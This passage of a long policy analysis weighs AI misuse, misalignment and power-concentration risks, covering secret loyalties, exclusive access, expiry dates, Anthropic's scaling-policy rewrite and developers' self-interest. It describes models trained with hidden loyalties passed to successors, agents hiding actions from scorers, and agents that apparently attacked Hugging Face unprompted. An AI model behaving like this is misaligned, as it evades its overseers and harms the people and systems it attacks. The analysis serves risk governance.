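| Exclusive access | Surpass top experts at hacking, weapons design, strategy or persuasion | Nowhere outside the project that built it |

All three require AI much more capable than the systems of April 2025, when the report appeared. The route through open loyalty may begin with an ordinary dispute over rules. For example, an army might buy robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without clear instructions about which comes first. In a crisis, few people would insist on settling the question before the robots arrived. This route can succeed only when AI can replace most of the people who might refuse an order, so it belongs mainly to the last stage.

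Building secret loyalty into a model becomes much easier once AI does the research. In 2025, developers could train a model to deceive its users, but the deception was crude and took a lot of technical work, which colleagues might notice. A chief executive whose researchers were AI systems could tell them to build the loyalty into the next model, and that model could pass it on to its successors. A coup might come years later, after an army had bought the systems.

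Exclusive access could become dangerous first because it doesn't require anyone else to adopt the AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, so AI that could hack into part of an army's automated forces might be enough. Automated research would also widen the gap between the leading project and everyone else. Davidson put a 40% chance on software improvements alone producing three years' worth of progress in the first four months after full automation. If that happened, a company four months ahead of its rivals would have something like the advantage ChatGPT had over GPT-2. Its leaders could also keep the best systems from their own staff, who would no longer need access to them.

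The evidence to watch therefore differs by route. For open loyalty, it is which jobs governments give to AI and whose orders the AI follows. For secret loyalty, it is whether independent auditors can see how a company trains its models. For exclusive access, it is how long a company keeps the strongest models in-house and who may use them there.

### Whether misuse comes first and takeover last

Many people expect misuse first, then power grabs, and AI takeover last. They reason that a terrorist needs only good advice, a plotter needs AI that can replace many people, and a takeover needs AI that can defeat everybody. This order is plausible for completed catastrophes, but the evidence so far supports it less well for warning signs. In mid-2025, AI gave novices little measurable help in the laboratory. A year later, agents attacked another company without anyone asking them to. The comparison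 involves different models and fields, so it cannot establish a sequence, but it shows that serious misaligned behaviour can appear before misuse becomes common.

Even a correct prediction of the order in which catastrophes will occur would be a poor guide to where effort should go first. Someone could give AI systems a secret loyalty during the research stage and use it only once armies run on AI. The best time to prevent this is before the first generation with that loyalty exists, while people still read the training code. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want protections in place before AI can give real help with a coup, which means starting even earlier.

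The worked example can show how splitting time into stages affects a policy choice. Suppose the next few years contain half of the example's misuse risk, but only a tenth of its takeover and power-grab risk, and *s* is 1. The losses in points are:

| Option | Next few years | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Single project | 2.2 | 18.2 |
| Licensed projects | **2.0** | 15.6 |
| Open access | 2.2 | **15.0** |

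Licensing is best at first and open access is best later. Switching between them gives a total loss of 17.0 points, slightly less than the 17.2 from open access throughout. But this comparison assumes that the early choice has no effect on the later risks. By the time the government wanted to switch to open access, the licensed companies might be powerful enough to stop it.

### Limited access to GPT-6 Astra

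In September 2026, OpenAI limited the strongest cyber features of its model GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers. This curbs misuse, but it also gives that group exclusive access.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expected this conflict. They thought companies would keep the most powerful hacking abilities from the public for safety reasons, but that these limits might not bind the people at the top. A chief executive could demand unrestricted use to work faster, and a head of state could demand it on national security grounds. The three authors propose sharing these abilities with several independent groups rather than publishing them.

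Barak's essay, which predates the decision, supports both sides. An AI's ability to attack computers is easier to measure than most risks, so a limit on it could meet his standard for a narrow restriction. But he also wants defenders and overseers to have strong AI, so how well the limit fits his view depends largely on who the testers are. Giving access to hospitals' security suppliers, rival companies and a legislature's technical staff would spread power more widely than giving it to a few government agencies.

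Suppose, with invented numbers, that the limit cuts the chance of a misuse catastrophe by 1 percentage point and raises the chance of a power grab by 0.1 points. With misuse weighted at 0.2 and *s* at 0.5, it prevents 0.2 points of loss and adds 0.05, so it is worthwhile. A year later, criminals might have open models that are nearly as good, while the testers have come to depend on OpenAI and gained a larger lead over everyone else. If the limit then cut misuse risk by only 0.2 points and raised power-grab risk by 0.2, it would prevent 0.04 points of loss and add 0.1. It would do more harm than good, which is one argument for giving such limits an expiry date.

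### If advanced AI arrives sooner or later

The weights also depend on when AI research is fully automated. Two researchers compared automation in 2027, 2035 and 2045 by estimating the chance of reaching something close to the best possible future, assuming no AI takeover. One gave 21%, 27% and 14%, and the other 4.4%, 6.8% and 4.3%, figures they describe as guesses. Both rated 2035 best. They worry about extreme concentration of power if AI comes very early, and about the influence of authoritarian governments, particularly China's, if it comes late.

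This affects how to divide effort between dates, because preventing a takeover is worth more when the future it saves is better. On these figures, lowering takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case does as much good as lowering it by about 1.3 or 1.5 points in the 2027 case. They still think people who can start useful work immediately may do more good by preparing for an early date, when few others will have had time to help. They suggest that funders focus on dates closer to 2035, since large sums take time to spend well.

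One researcher's estimates of extreme power concentration also show that the total risk can stay steady while its causes change. In the table, the researcher multiplies the chance that a country comes to dominate the world by the chance that power within it then becomes extremely concentrated.

| Full automation in | Dominant United States | Dominant China | Researcher's overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
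| 2027 | 85% × 22% ≈ 19% | 10% × 50% = 5% | 24% |
| 2035 | 55% × 10% ≈ 6% | 30% × 50% = 15% | 20% |
| 2045 | 35% × 7% ≈ 2% | 50% × 50% = 25% | 25% |

The parts do not add up exactly because the figures are rough. The overall risk barely changes between 2027 and 2045, but most of it moves from the United States to China. That shift is a reason to revise the weights, because safeguards inside American companies and agencies address most of the risk in the first row and very little in the last. The figures depend heavily on the guess that Chinese dominance would lead to extreme concentration half the time.

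### When to redo the weighing

The Hugging Face break-in is also a warning about missed signals. The behaviour behind it had appeared in OpenAI's research environment in May, more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. A plan to reconsider "if something serious happens" leaves too much to the people who would have to interrupt their own work. It is better to write the triggers down beforehand. A government or fund could redo the weighing when any of these happens:

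1. A test crosses a line set before anyone saw the result, such as novices with AI succeeding five times as often as novices without it. Experts need a test of their own.
2. A system does something that the last weighing assumed it could not or would not do, even if no harm follows. Agents that hide their actions from a scorer would qualify.
3. A company can carry on most of its AI research without most of its researchers, or starts keeping its best models inside for much longer.
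4. A government gives AI a job in which a person could have refused an order, above all in the army or police.
5. A restriction on access has lasted long enough for open models to catch up with the ability it covers.

For each trigger, the analyst should also record which estimate would change and roughly by how much. This makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result or to raise every estimate because of one dramatic event. Somebody other than the team that runs the AI should decide whether a trigger has occurred.

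Regular reviews are still necessary, because some changes are too gradual to set off any trigger. The faster AI progresses, the more often reviews should happen. If automated research did produce three years of progress in four months, AI would be improving nine times as fast as before, and a body that used to review its estimates once a year would need to review them about every six weeks to keep up.

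## Keeping options open with reversible safeguards and expiry dates

A review is useful only if the government can still act on what it finds. A policy that can be changed later may therefore be better even if it looks slightly worse today. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping a choice open until more evidence arrives.

### What waiting is worth

The idea of keeping options open comes from economists who studied whether to build on wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, considered irreversible decisions with uncertain benefits. A planner who will learn more later has a reason to wait, which a comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out.

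Suppose a dam in a valley would be worth 10, and the untouched valley will turn out to be worth either 4 or 14, with equal chances. A planner who decides now by comparing averages builds the dam, because the valley's average is 9. A planner who waits to learn the valley's worth can keep it if it is worth 14 and build the dam if it is worth 4, for an average of 12. Waiting is better even for a planner who doesn't mind risk, because the comparison uses only averages. The OECD gives three conditions for this benefit: uncertainty, an irreversible step and a chance to learn more before taking it.

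A government that is unsure about *s*, the weight of a power grab, is in a similar position. Suppose *s* is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1. With the worked example's invented probabilities, the losses in points are:

| Choice | *s* = 0.1 | *s* = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single project now | 9.6 | 20.4 | 15.0 |
| Licensed projects now | 11.3 | 17.6 | 14.45 |
| Open access now | 13.6 | 17.2 | 15.4 |
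| Learn *s*, then choose | 9.6 | 17.2 | **13.4** |

A government that must make a permanent choice should choose licensed projects, with an expected loss of 14.45 points. If it could learn *s* before choosing, it would choose the single project in one case and open access in the other, and its expected loss would fall to 13.4 points. Waiting to learn *s* can therefore reduce the expected loss by up to 1.05 points.

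That figure is a ceiling because no study will reveal *s* exactly. Suppose the evidence points to the right value 80% of the time. If it points to 0.1, the government chooses the single project and expects to lose 11.8 points. If it points to 1, the government chooses licensed projects and expects to lose 16.3, because the remaining doubt makes open access slightly worse. The average is about 14.05, so waiting is now worth only 0.4 points.

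Waiting may also not produce the evidence. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would come with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. A government can learn some things about AI by waiting, such as how quickly open models catch up. But it has to run a national AI project to learn whether inspectors can supervise one. A small trial, such as a public project with capped computing power, could provide some of that evidence without committing the government to a merger.

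The case for waiting is also less secure when the choice is a matter of degree, such as how many companies to license. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about all-or-nothing choices need changing in such cases. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the preference for flexibility holds more widely than economists had recognised. That preference does not hold, however, when people are very unwilling to trade welfare at one time for welfare at another.

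### Why the extremes are hard to leave

Open access and the single project are both hard to undo. Nobody can recall published weights. A government can still ban the next release, which limits the damage if older models soon fall behind, but a model that can help someone make a pathogen keeps that ability even after newer models surpass it.

To dissolve a single project, ministers, judges and legislators would have to overrule the organisation with the best AI in the country. Suppose a government starts with a single project and would switch to open access if it learned that *s* was 1. If the switch succeeds half the time, the average loss falls from 15.0 to 14.2 points, which is slightly better than permanent licensing. The switch needs at least a 34% chance of success for this approach to beat permanent licensing.

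However, the switch is probably less likely to succeed when *s* is 1, since one reason for a high *s* is that the regime is hard to remove. If the switch had only a 10% chance of success when *s* was 1, the average loss would be 14.8 points, and permanent licensing would be better. The government therefore needs reason to believe that it could close the project in the case where it would want to, and a general promise that "the project can be closed later" is not enough.

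Licensed projects leave the most room to adjust in either direction, although the companies may gain enough influence to block a change. A 30% chance of their blocking it would reduce the gain from learning *s* exactly from 1.05 points to about 0.74.

### The cost of delay

The government's policy while it waits for evidence also matters, because AI companies keep working in the meantime. Suppose a fifth of the total risk falls in the years before the evidence arrives. If the government licenses projects during those years, the expected loss is (0.2 × 14.45) + (0.8 × 13.4) = 13.61 points, which is still 0.84 points lower than under permanent licensing.

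Suppose instead that the government does nothing, and that companies racing without rules would cause a loss of 20 points over the whole period. The loss is then (0.2 × 20) + (0.8 × 13.4) = 14.7 points, and the government would have done better to license projects permanently on the first day. So waiting for more evidence makes sense only if a tolerable arrangement is in place in the meantime.

Waiting can also close off options. If one company builds a long lead while officials study the question, the government may end up with a single project without having decided to have only one. There will always be another study to wait for, so the government should set a date by which it will decide with whatever evidence it has.

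### Tools that keep a choice open

Several kinds of rule let a government or company act now and reconsider later. They differ in who can extend them and in what happens if nobody does anything.

| Tool | How it works | Who decides what comes next | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | A few users get a model first, and others follow after tests | The developer, or a regulator | Access stays narrow |
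| Time-limited licence | A company may train or sell a model until a set date | The regulator | The permission ends |
| Sunset clause | A law expires on a set date | The legislature | The law ends |
| Review clause | An official body has to report on a law by a set date | Whoever receives the report | The law continues |
| Conditional commitment | A promise to act if something happens, such as a failed safety test | Whoever judges whether it has happened | Nothing changes |

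**Staged release** is reversible as long as the developer keeps the weights and can cut off a user who turns out to be dangerous. The developer has to decide what conditions must be met before more people get access. Without a date for the next stage, a temporary restriction can become a permanent advantage for the first users. A company can also stage its own use of a model. In November 2026 Anthropic announced a 14-day waiting period before it uses a newly trained model for research on future models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

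Under a time-limited licence, the company has to show at each renewal that it still deserves permission. The licence should state what happens to existing models when it expires, because a company with millions of customers can otherwise argue that refusing renewal would be too disruptive.

A company whose short licence might not be renewed next year has less reason to build an expensive, well-guarded data centre. Firms can rarely recover money they have spent on a project, so they tend to hold back when the future is uncertain. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, therefore stresses stable and credible policy where a government wants to encourage investment. One answer is to let the permission to train expire but make the security requirements permanent.

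**Review clauses** are weaker than sunset clauses because the law stays in force whatever the review finds. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks, also requires a state department to report each year on whether the law's definitions need updating. Annual review suits a fast-moving technology and avoids the risk of the protection lapsing by accident, but legislators can ignore the report.

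### What happens when laws reach their expiry dates

Supporters of sunset clauses hope that legislators will reconsider a law once the crisis behind it has passed. The record with security powers is mixed at best. The US Patriot Act made sweeping changes to counterterrorism law weeks after the attacks of September 2001 and had a sunset clause set for the end of 2005, as Prospect's *Coronavirus and parliament* recounts. Congress made most of the expiring powers permanent in 2006. Section 702, a US surveillance power dating from 2008, came up for renewal in 2023 amid alarm over misuse by FBI staff. Congress extended it for a few months, then renewed it in 2024.

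Lauenroth (2025), in *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, sees Section 702 as a success because each deadline made Congress deliberate. The 2001 and 2002 laws authorising the use of military force had no sunset clause. Lauenroth argues that one would almost certainly have narrowed the first law and removed the potential for abusing the second, though nobody can test that claim.

Critics argue that sunset clauses help entrench security powers. One plausible reason is that a temporary law is easier to pass, and few politicians want to be blamed for letting a power lapse just before an attack.

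Renewing a power can involve little thought, as British experience shows. In 2003 the House of Lords debated whether to renew a power to detain foreign terrorist suspects indefinitely, and only four members spoke, including the minister who proposed the renewal. Just 13 MPs attended the first debate on renewing the 2005 law that created control orders, according to the University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses*. Parliamentary procedure often limits such debates to 90 minutes.

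There is little systematic evidence on how often legislatures let temporary laws expire. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, noted that empirical studies were scarce. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *An Experimental Test of Sunset Clauses*, knew of no earlier experiment on whether a sunset clause changes people's support for a law.

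The clearest evidence on expiry dates comes from US states, many of which set them for agencies or regulations. *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* (Jones and Quandt, 2025) found the most consistent gains where the dates applied to whole agencies, though the gains varied a lot between states. Dates for individual rules helped only when legislators examined the rules properly and the rules lapsed unless renewed by a vote. According to the Mercatus Center, state auditors or legislative staff usually do the reviews, rather than the agencies themselves. These studies concern ordinary regulation, where nobody can use the power under review to resist the reviewers.

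Expiry dates can also remove protections that people still need. In July 2023 a US programme that required high-risk chemical plants to guard against terrorists lost its legal authority because Congress failed to renew it in time, without any official having to conclude that the danger was over.

The right default therefore depends on which mistake is worse. Suppose a legislature deadlocks 40% of the time, and there is an even chance that a measure is still needed at its expiry date. For an emergency merger of AI companies, suppose keeping it too long does 1 point of harm and ending it too early does 0.3. The average harm from deadlock is then 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.06 points if the merger expires by default, and 0.4 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.2 if it continues. For a rule that companies must protect model weights, the harms might be reversed, and it would be better for the rule to continue by default.

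Some measures, such as licensing, provide protection but also give companies power. It may be possible to separate the two, so that a company's exclusive access to a dangerous capability expires but its duty to guard the model remains.

### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

A safeguard that is easy to adjust is also easy to remove. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to add stricter safeguards if a model reached certain levels of capability, and to pause development and deployment if it could not put them in place. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the website of the research group GovAI.

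On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. Anthropic (2026) says the old policy had pushed it to build better defences against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons. But the company's tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high. Longer studies finished only after more powerful models had appeared. Governments had also moved slowly, and no company could meet the strictest security standards alone.

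Competition was another reason. A company that paused alone could fall behind less careful rivals and lose its ability to do safety research on the best models.

Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, gives another reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that a model had not reached a dangerous level, because declaring that it had could force the company to stop. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls. But if he is right about the pressure, a strict commitment can weaken the test that is supposed to trigger it.

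The old pledge was less firm than it looked. Its escape clause originally covered only an extreme emergency, but a later version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones was about to reach the same capabilities. Karnofsky accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says employees had described the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to.

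Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still promises some delays. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will also delay as needed to match their safety. Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless rival, although the company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

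Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The company may publish a change on the day it takes effect. By July 2026 it had issued nine versions of the policy, five of them that year. Most of the revisions were modest, but the same procedure allowed the company to drop its central promise without the agreement of anyone outside.

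Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more positively. They think Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway, and they prefer honesty to a promise it would not keep. The company now publishes dated safety goals and regular reports on the risk from its models, including some it uses only internally. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company reached one of those goals early, when it built an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards. But Williams and Freund object that the company largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also prefers that Anthropic break its promise openly rather than silently, but concludes that it is basically giving up hard barriers to releasing models.

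The disagreement is about whether to trust later decision-makers. The case for option value assumes that they will use new information well. Suppose the government in the worked example keeps its options open, but its successors have a chance *p* of choosing the single project whatever they learn. The expected loss is then 13.4 + 1.6*p*, compared with 14.45 for irreversible licensing, so flexibility is better only if *p* is below about 66%. The less reliable evidence described above makes flexibility worth only 0.4 points, which lowers the limit to about 42%.

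Anthropic later slowed down without the pledge. In November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next one from November to January. It would review its progress then and extend the delay if it was not satisfied, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news. So a company can pause voluntarily, and investors don't always punish it. But Anthropic said no particular safety problem had prompted the training delay, so the episode doesn't show what it would do if it had a dangerous model and close competitors. The company also chose the length of the delay and will decide for itself whether to extend it.

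A compromise is to make safeguards easier to strengthen than to weaken. A company could tighten its policy at once, but before loosening it would have to give six months' notice, publish its reasons and get the consent of an outside body. The notice would give governments or rivals time to respond. The company could still drop a rule that turned out to be harmful, which addresses Karnofsky's main worry about binding promises.

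### A checklist for judging a hedge

A hedge is a measure that costs something now in order to keep later choices open. Before adopting one, a government, company or fund can ask:

1. What could we learn that would change the choice, and will we learn it by waiting or only by acting?
2. How much risk builds up in the meantime, and under which arrangement?
3. Could we still reverse the measure in the case where we would most want to?
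4. Who decides whether to renew it, and does that person or body gain power from renewal?
5. What happens if nobody decides, and is that the less harmful mistake?
6. How soon does the decision come, compared with the speed at which AI is improving?
7. Could somebody remove the safeguard quickly when it becomes inconvenient?

A proposal to merge all AI companies for two years, with the president free to extend the merger, fails several of these tests. Two years may be long enough for the project to gain a decisive lead, the president would control both the project and its renewal, and the companies that could have replaced it may have lost their staff by then. The proposal would be safer if the merger ended after two years unless the legislature voted to renew it, if independent inspectors reported before each vote, and if at least two companies kept the staff and computers needed to start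 again.

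## Checking for self-interest in those who do the weighing

A president who can extend an emergency merger of AI companies has a reason to find that the emergency is not over. Most of the people who make the estimates used in a weighing have a similar conflict of interest, because they work for a company, a government or a fund that gains from some answers and loses from others. They can be sincere and still lean towards the answer that suits them.

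### How the argument for taking control works

A developer whose fear of misuse leads it to race, as described earlier, reasons roughly like this:

1. Someone will build AI powerful enough to do catastrophic harm, whatever we do.
2. Whoever builds it first can misuse it, or can use it to stop others from doing so.
3. We are more trustworthy than the others who might build it first.
4. So we should build it first.
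5. Until then, other people should have as little access as possible, and we should release only what we need to pay for the work.

A government that fears developers can likewise conclude that it should hold the most capable AI, because companies answer to their owners while officials answer to voters.

Self-interest can affect any of these steps. For example, people who accept that AI is coming anyway don't have to consider not building it. But self-interest can most easily affect a developer's claim to be more trustworthy than everyone else. The evidence for that claim is mostly about motives, and the people making it stand to gain money and power if others accept it. Also, if five developers each believe they are the most trustworthy, at least four are wrong.

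A little self-trust can change the result of a weighing. The table uses the invented figures from the worked example, with *s*, the weight of a power grab, set to 1. Each of the last two rows changes one estimate, and the other columns give the expected losses in points.

| Who fills in the estimates | Changed estimate | Single project | Licensed projects | Open access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral analyst | None | 20.4 | 17.6 | **17.2** |
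| Government that trusts itself | Power grab under a single project: 8%, not 12% | **16.4** | 17.6 | 17.2 |
| Licensed company that trusts itself | Power grab under licensed projects: 5%, not 7% | 20.4 | **15.6** | 17.2 |

The claim is not always self-serving. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that democracies must move fast enough to stay ahead of autocracies, Semafor reported. Outsiders can check part of that comparison, because voters can remove the leaders of a democracy. It is much harder to check whether one American company's executives have better motives than another's.

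### Experiments on self-serving judgement

Psychologists and economists call this tendency self-serving bias. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments in which the bias made negotiations fail, and traces it to people evaluating information selectively.

In these experiments, the organisers randomly assign two people the roles of plaintiff and defendant in a $100,000 lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Both players read the same 27 pages about the case, and each predicts what a judge who read those pages awarded. Players are rewarded for accuracy, but in early versions plaintiffs predicted almost twice as much as defendants.

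*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) tested a remedy on 49 pairs of MBA students. Each pair had 30 minutes to settle, and each side paid $5,000 in imaginary legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. If they didn't settle, the judge's award of $30,560 applied. The results counted towards the students' grades. Before negotiating, about half the pairs had to list the weaknesses in their own case.

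| Result | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average gap between the two predictions | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The gap was about 70% of the actual award without the list, and small enough to be due to chance with it. In earlier work, just telling people about the bias had made no difference. They expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were immune.

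Babcock and colleagues also describe an older study of fair pay. Participants learned that one person had received $25 for seven hours' work, and said what another should get for ten. Those told they had worked the ten hours said $35.24 on average, close to the same hourly rate. Those told they had worked the seven hours said $30.29. Paying by the hour and paying everyone the same are both defensible principles, and people leaned towards the one that favoured them. People choosing a value for *s* have at least as much room to favour themselves.

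The results carry over to AI only in part. The participants were students who had half an hour and little at stake, though Babcock and colleagues cite evidence that experienced trial lawyers and negotiators of teachers' contracts may have the same bias. The researchers doubt that experience removes it, because someone who keeps losing in court can blame unfair judges. People who weigh AI risks get even less correction, because no judge will ever announce the correct value of *s*. That suggests their bias could be at least as large, but nobody has measured it.

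Bias is harder to prove in AI developers than in the students. The students got their roles at random, so the roles must have caused the gap. The head of an AI company chose the job, perhaps because they already believed that careful people should be building AI. So when a developer's beliefs match its interests, the beliefs may have come first.

### The OpenAI founders' emails

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* shows OpenAI's founders noticing self-interest in each other. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

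By 2017 OpenAI's founders had realised they would need billions of dollars and were planning a for-profit company. According to OpenAI (2024), in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, Musk demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the role of chief executive.

That September two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, sent Musk an email titled "Honest Thoughts". ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes their objection that Musk said he did not want to control the final AGI, but had shown in the negotiation that absolute control mattered a great deal to him. Musk worried that Demis Hassabis, who runs the rival laboratory DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". Brockman and Sutskever shared that worry, so they thought it was a bad idea to give Musk the same opportunity. As Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* shows, they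 expected him to keep control once the company made real progress, whatever he intended at the time.

In the same email, quoted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, they also asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals.

OpenAI released many of these emails while fighting a lawsuit against Musk, so the selection probably favours the company. Brockman and Sutskever also had something to gain, since less control for Musk meant more for everyone else. But their refusal cost OpenAI funding. Musk withheld money during the talks, according to OpenAI, and Reid Hoffman covered salaries and operating costs in the meantime.

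Musk then left, saying that Google needed a serious competitor and that he would build one. He now leads xAI. Amodei left too, and told a Council on Foreign Relations audience that he and his colleagues felt OpenAI's leaders were not taking the issues seriously. OpenAI, Anthropic and arguably xAI therefore each began partly because their founders distrusted another developer, and each added a competitor to the race.

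### The risks that companies agree to guard against

If self-interest affects which risks developers take seriously, they would be most likely to neglect the concentration of power in their own hands. Barak, in Windows on Theory, cites the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as policies that cover catastrophic misuse, which often means cyberattacks and biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. He treats the concentration of power as a separate kind of disaster and mentions no threshold for it in these policies.

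An innocent explanation is that a company can test whether a model helps a novice make a weapon, but no test of the model can show whether its owners will abuse it. Still, companies could set thresholds for things they can measure, such as how long they use a model internally before anyone outside has access. Difficulty measuring abuse explains why such thresholds came later than those for weapons, but it doesn't explain leaving them out permanently.

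The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers similar ground. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. Each company agrees to four layers of oversight:

- internal controls on its models;
- an internal team that checks the controls;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board.

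The accord's text, most of which appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, names cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that hack into systems, but not power concentration. The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies will meet to set the standards themselves.

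*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the agreement's terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", while Amodei called it only "a start".

A president and the leading AI companies are the parties best placed to concentrate power with AI. Each usually has a reason to point out the danger from the other, but an agreement they write together can easily leave out a risk that embarrasses both. However, the summer's hacking incidents explain the list more simply, and the promised audits might uncover secret loyalties anyway.

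Anthropic does address the concentration of power in another document, *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values it wants its AI model Claude to have and which it uses in training. According to a summary on The Gentle Light, the document instructs Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate illegitimate power, even if the request comes from Anthropic. A company that cared only about its own position would have little reason to include that instruction.

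But Anthropic also trains the model and can rewrite the document. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thezvi notes that the company has not said who must approve such changes, though he thinks it is too early to make them difficult. A writer for Lawfare argues that treating Claude as a good person obscures the fact that power lies with the company that builds and sells it. Barak also objects to relying on a model's character, but he works for a rival company, so the same caution applies to him.

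### Amodei's call to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published that September, Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet. His plan had three steps:

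1. Companies give outside evaluators a permanent place inside, with access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

The plan suits Anthropic in several ways. Amodei wrote that coordination would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier, and a limit on everyone's speed would tend to keep them there. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also wants stronger limits on chip sales to China and on distillation (training one model on another's answers). Anthropic was preparing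 to go public at the time, and a reputation for caution might help with that. Alberto also quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese newspaper, which saw the plan as an attempt to protect American dominance.

A slowdown could also concentrate power, depending on what slows. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown but said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. The companies would lose sales by doing this, but it would widen the gap between the AI their own people can use and the AI available to everyone else.

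Other parts of Amodei's position go against his company's interest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposes laws requiring risk assessments, audits and speed limits. He wants states to stay free to pass stricter rules, and he opposes any weakening of companies' legal liability for harm. He also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

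thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost to itself, but says that at other times it doesn't. He also reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

### When an interested party is right

A conclusion can be true even if the person arguing for it benefits from it. Amodei would gain from a slowdown that preserved his company's lead, but readers don't have to take his word for what happened in the Hugging Face attack, because METR's investigators read the transcripts. A speaker's motives matter most for claims that nobody can check, such as how far the speaker can be trusted with power, and hardly matter where outsiders can check the evidence.

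Actions are better evidence of motives than statements, provided that a self-interested company would be unlikely to take the same action. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a company puts safety first. These figures are invented:

| What the company does | Chance if it puts safety first | Chance if it doesn't | New estimate that it puts safety first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls for an industry-wide slowdown | 60% | 50% | 55% |
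| Gives evaluators partial access | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Gives evaluators full access | 60% | 15% | 80% |

The call alone is weak evidence of good motives, because a company that wanted to protect its lead might make it too. Full access is stronger evidence because it could embarrass the company. If thezvi is right about the limits on access, this evidence should raise readers' estimate of both companies' motives only slightly.

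### Funders and the safety community

Charitable funders and independent researchers have interests as well. A donor with a fortune in AI stock gets richer when AI companies do well. People who work on misalignment have careers that depend on others seeing it as a leading risk, and people founding the new field of power concentration gain influence if it grows. Staff also move between these groups and AI companies. Karnofsky, who co-founded the largest grantmaker in AI safety, later led Anthropic's rewrite of its safety policy.

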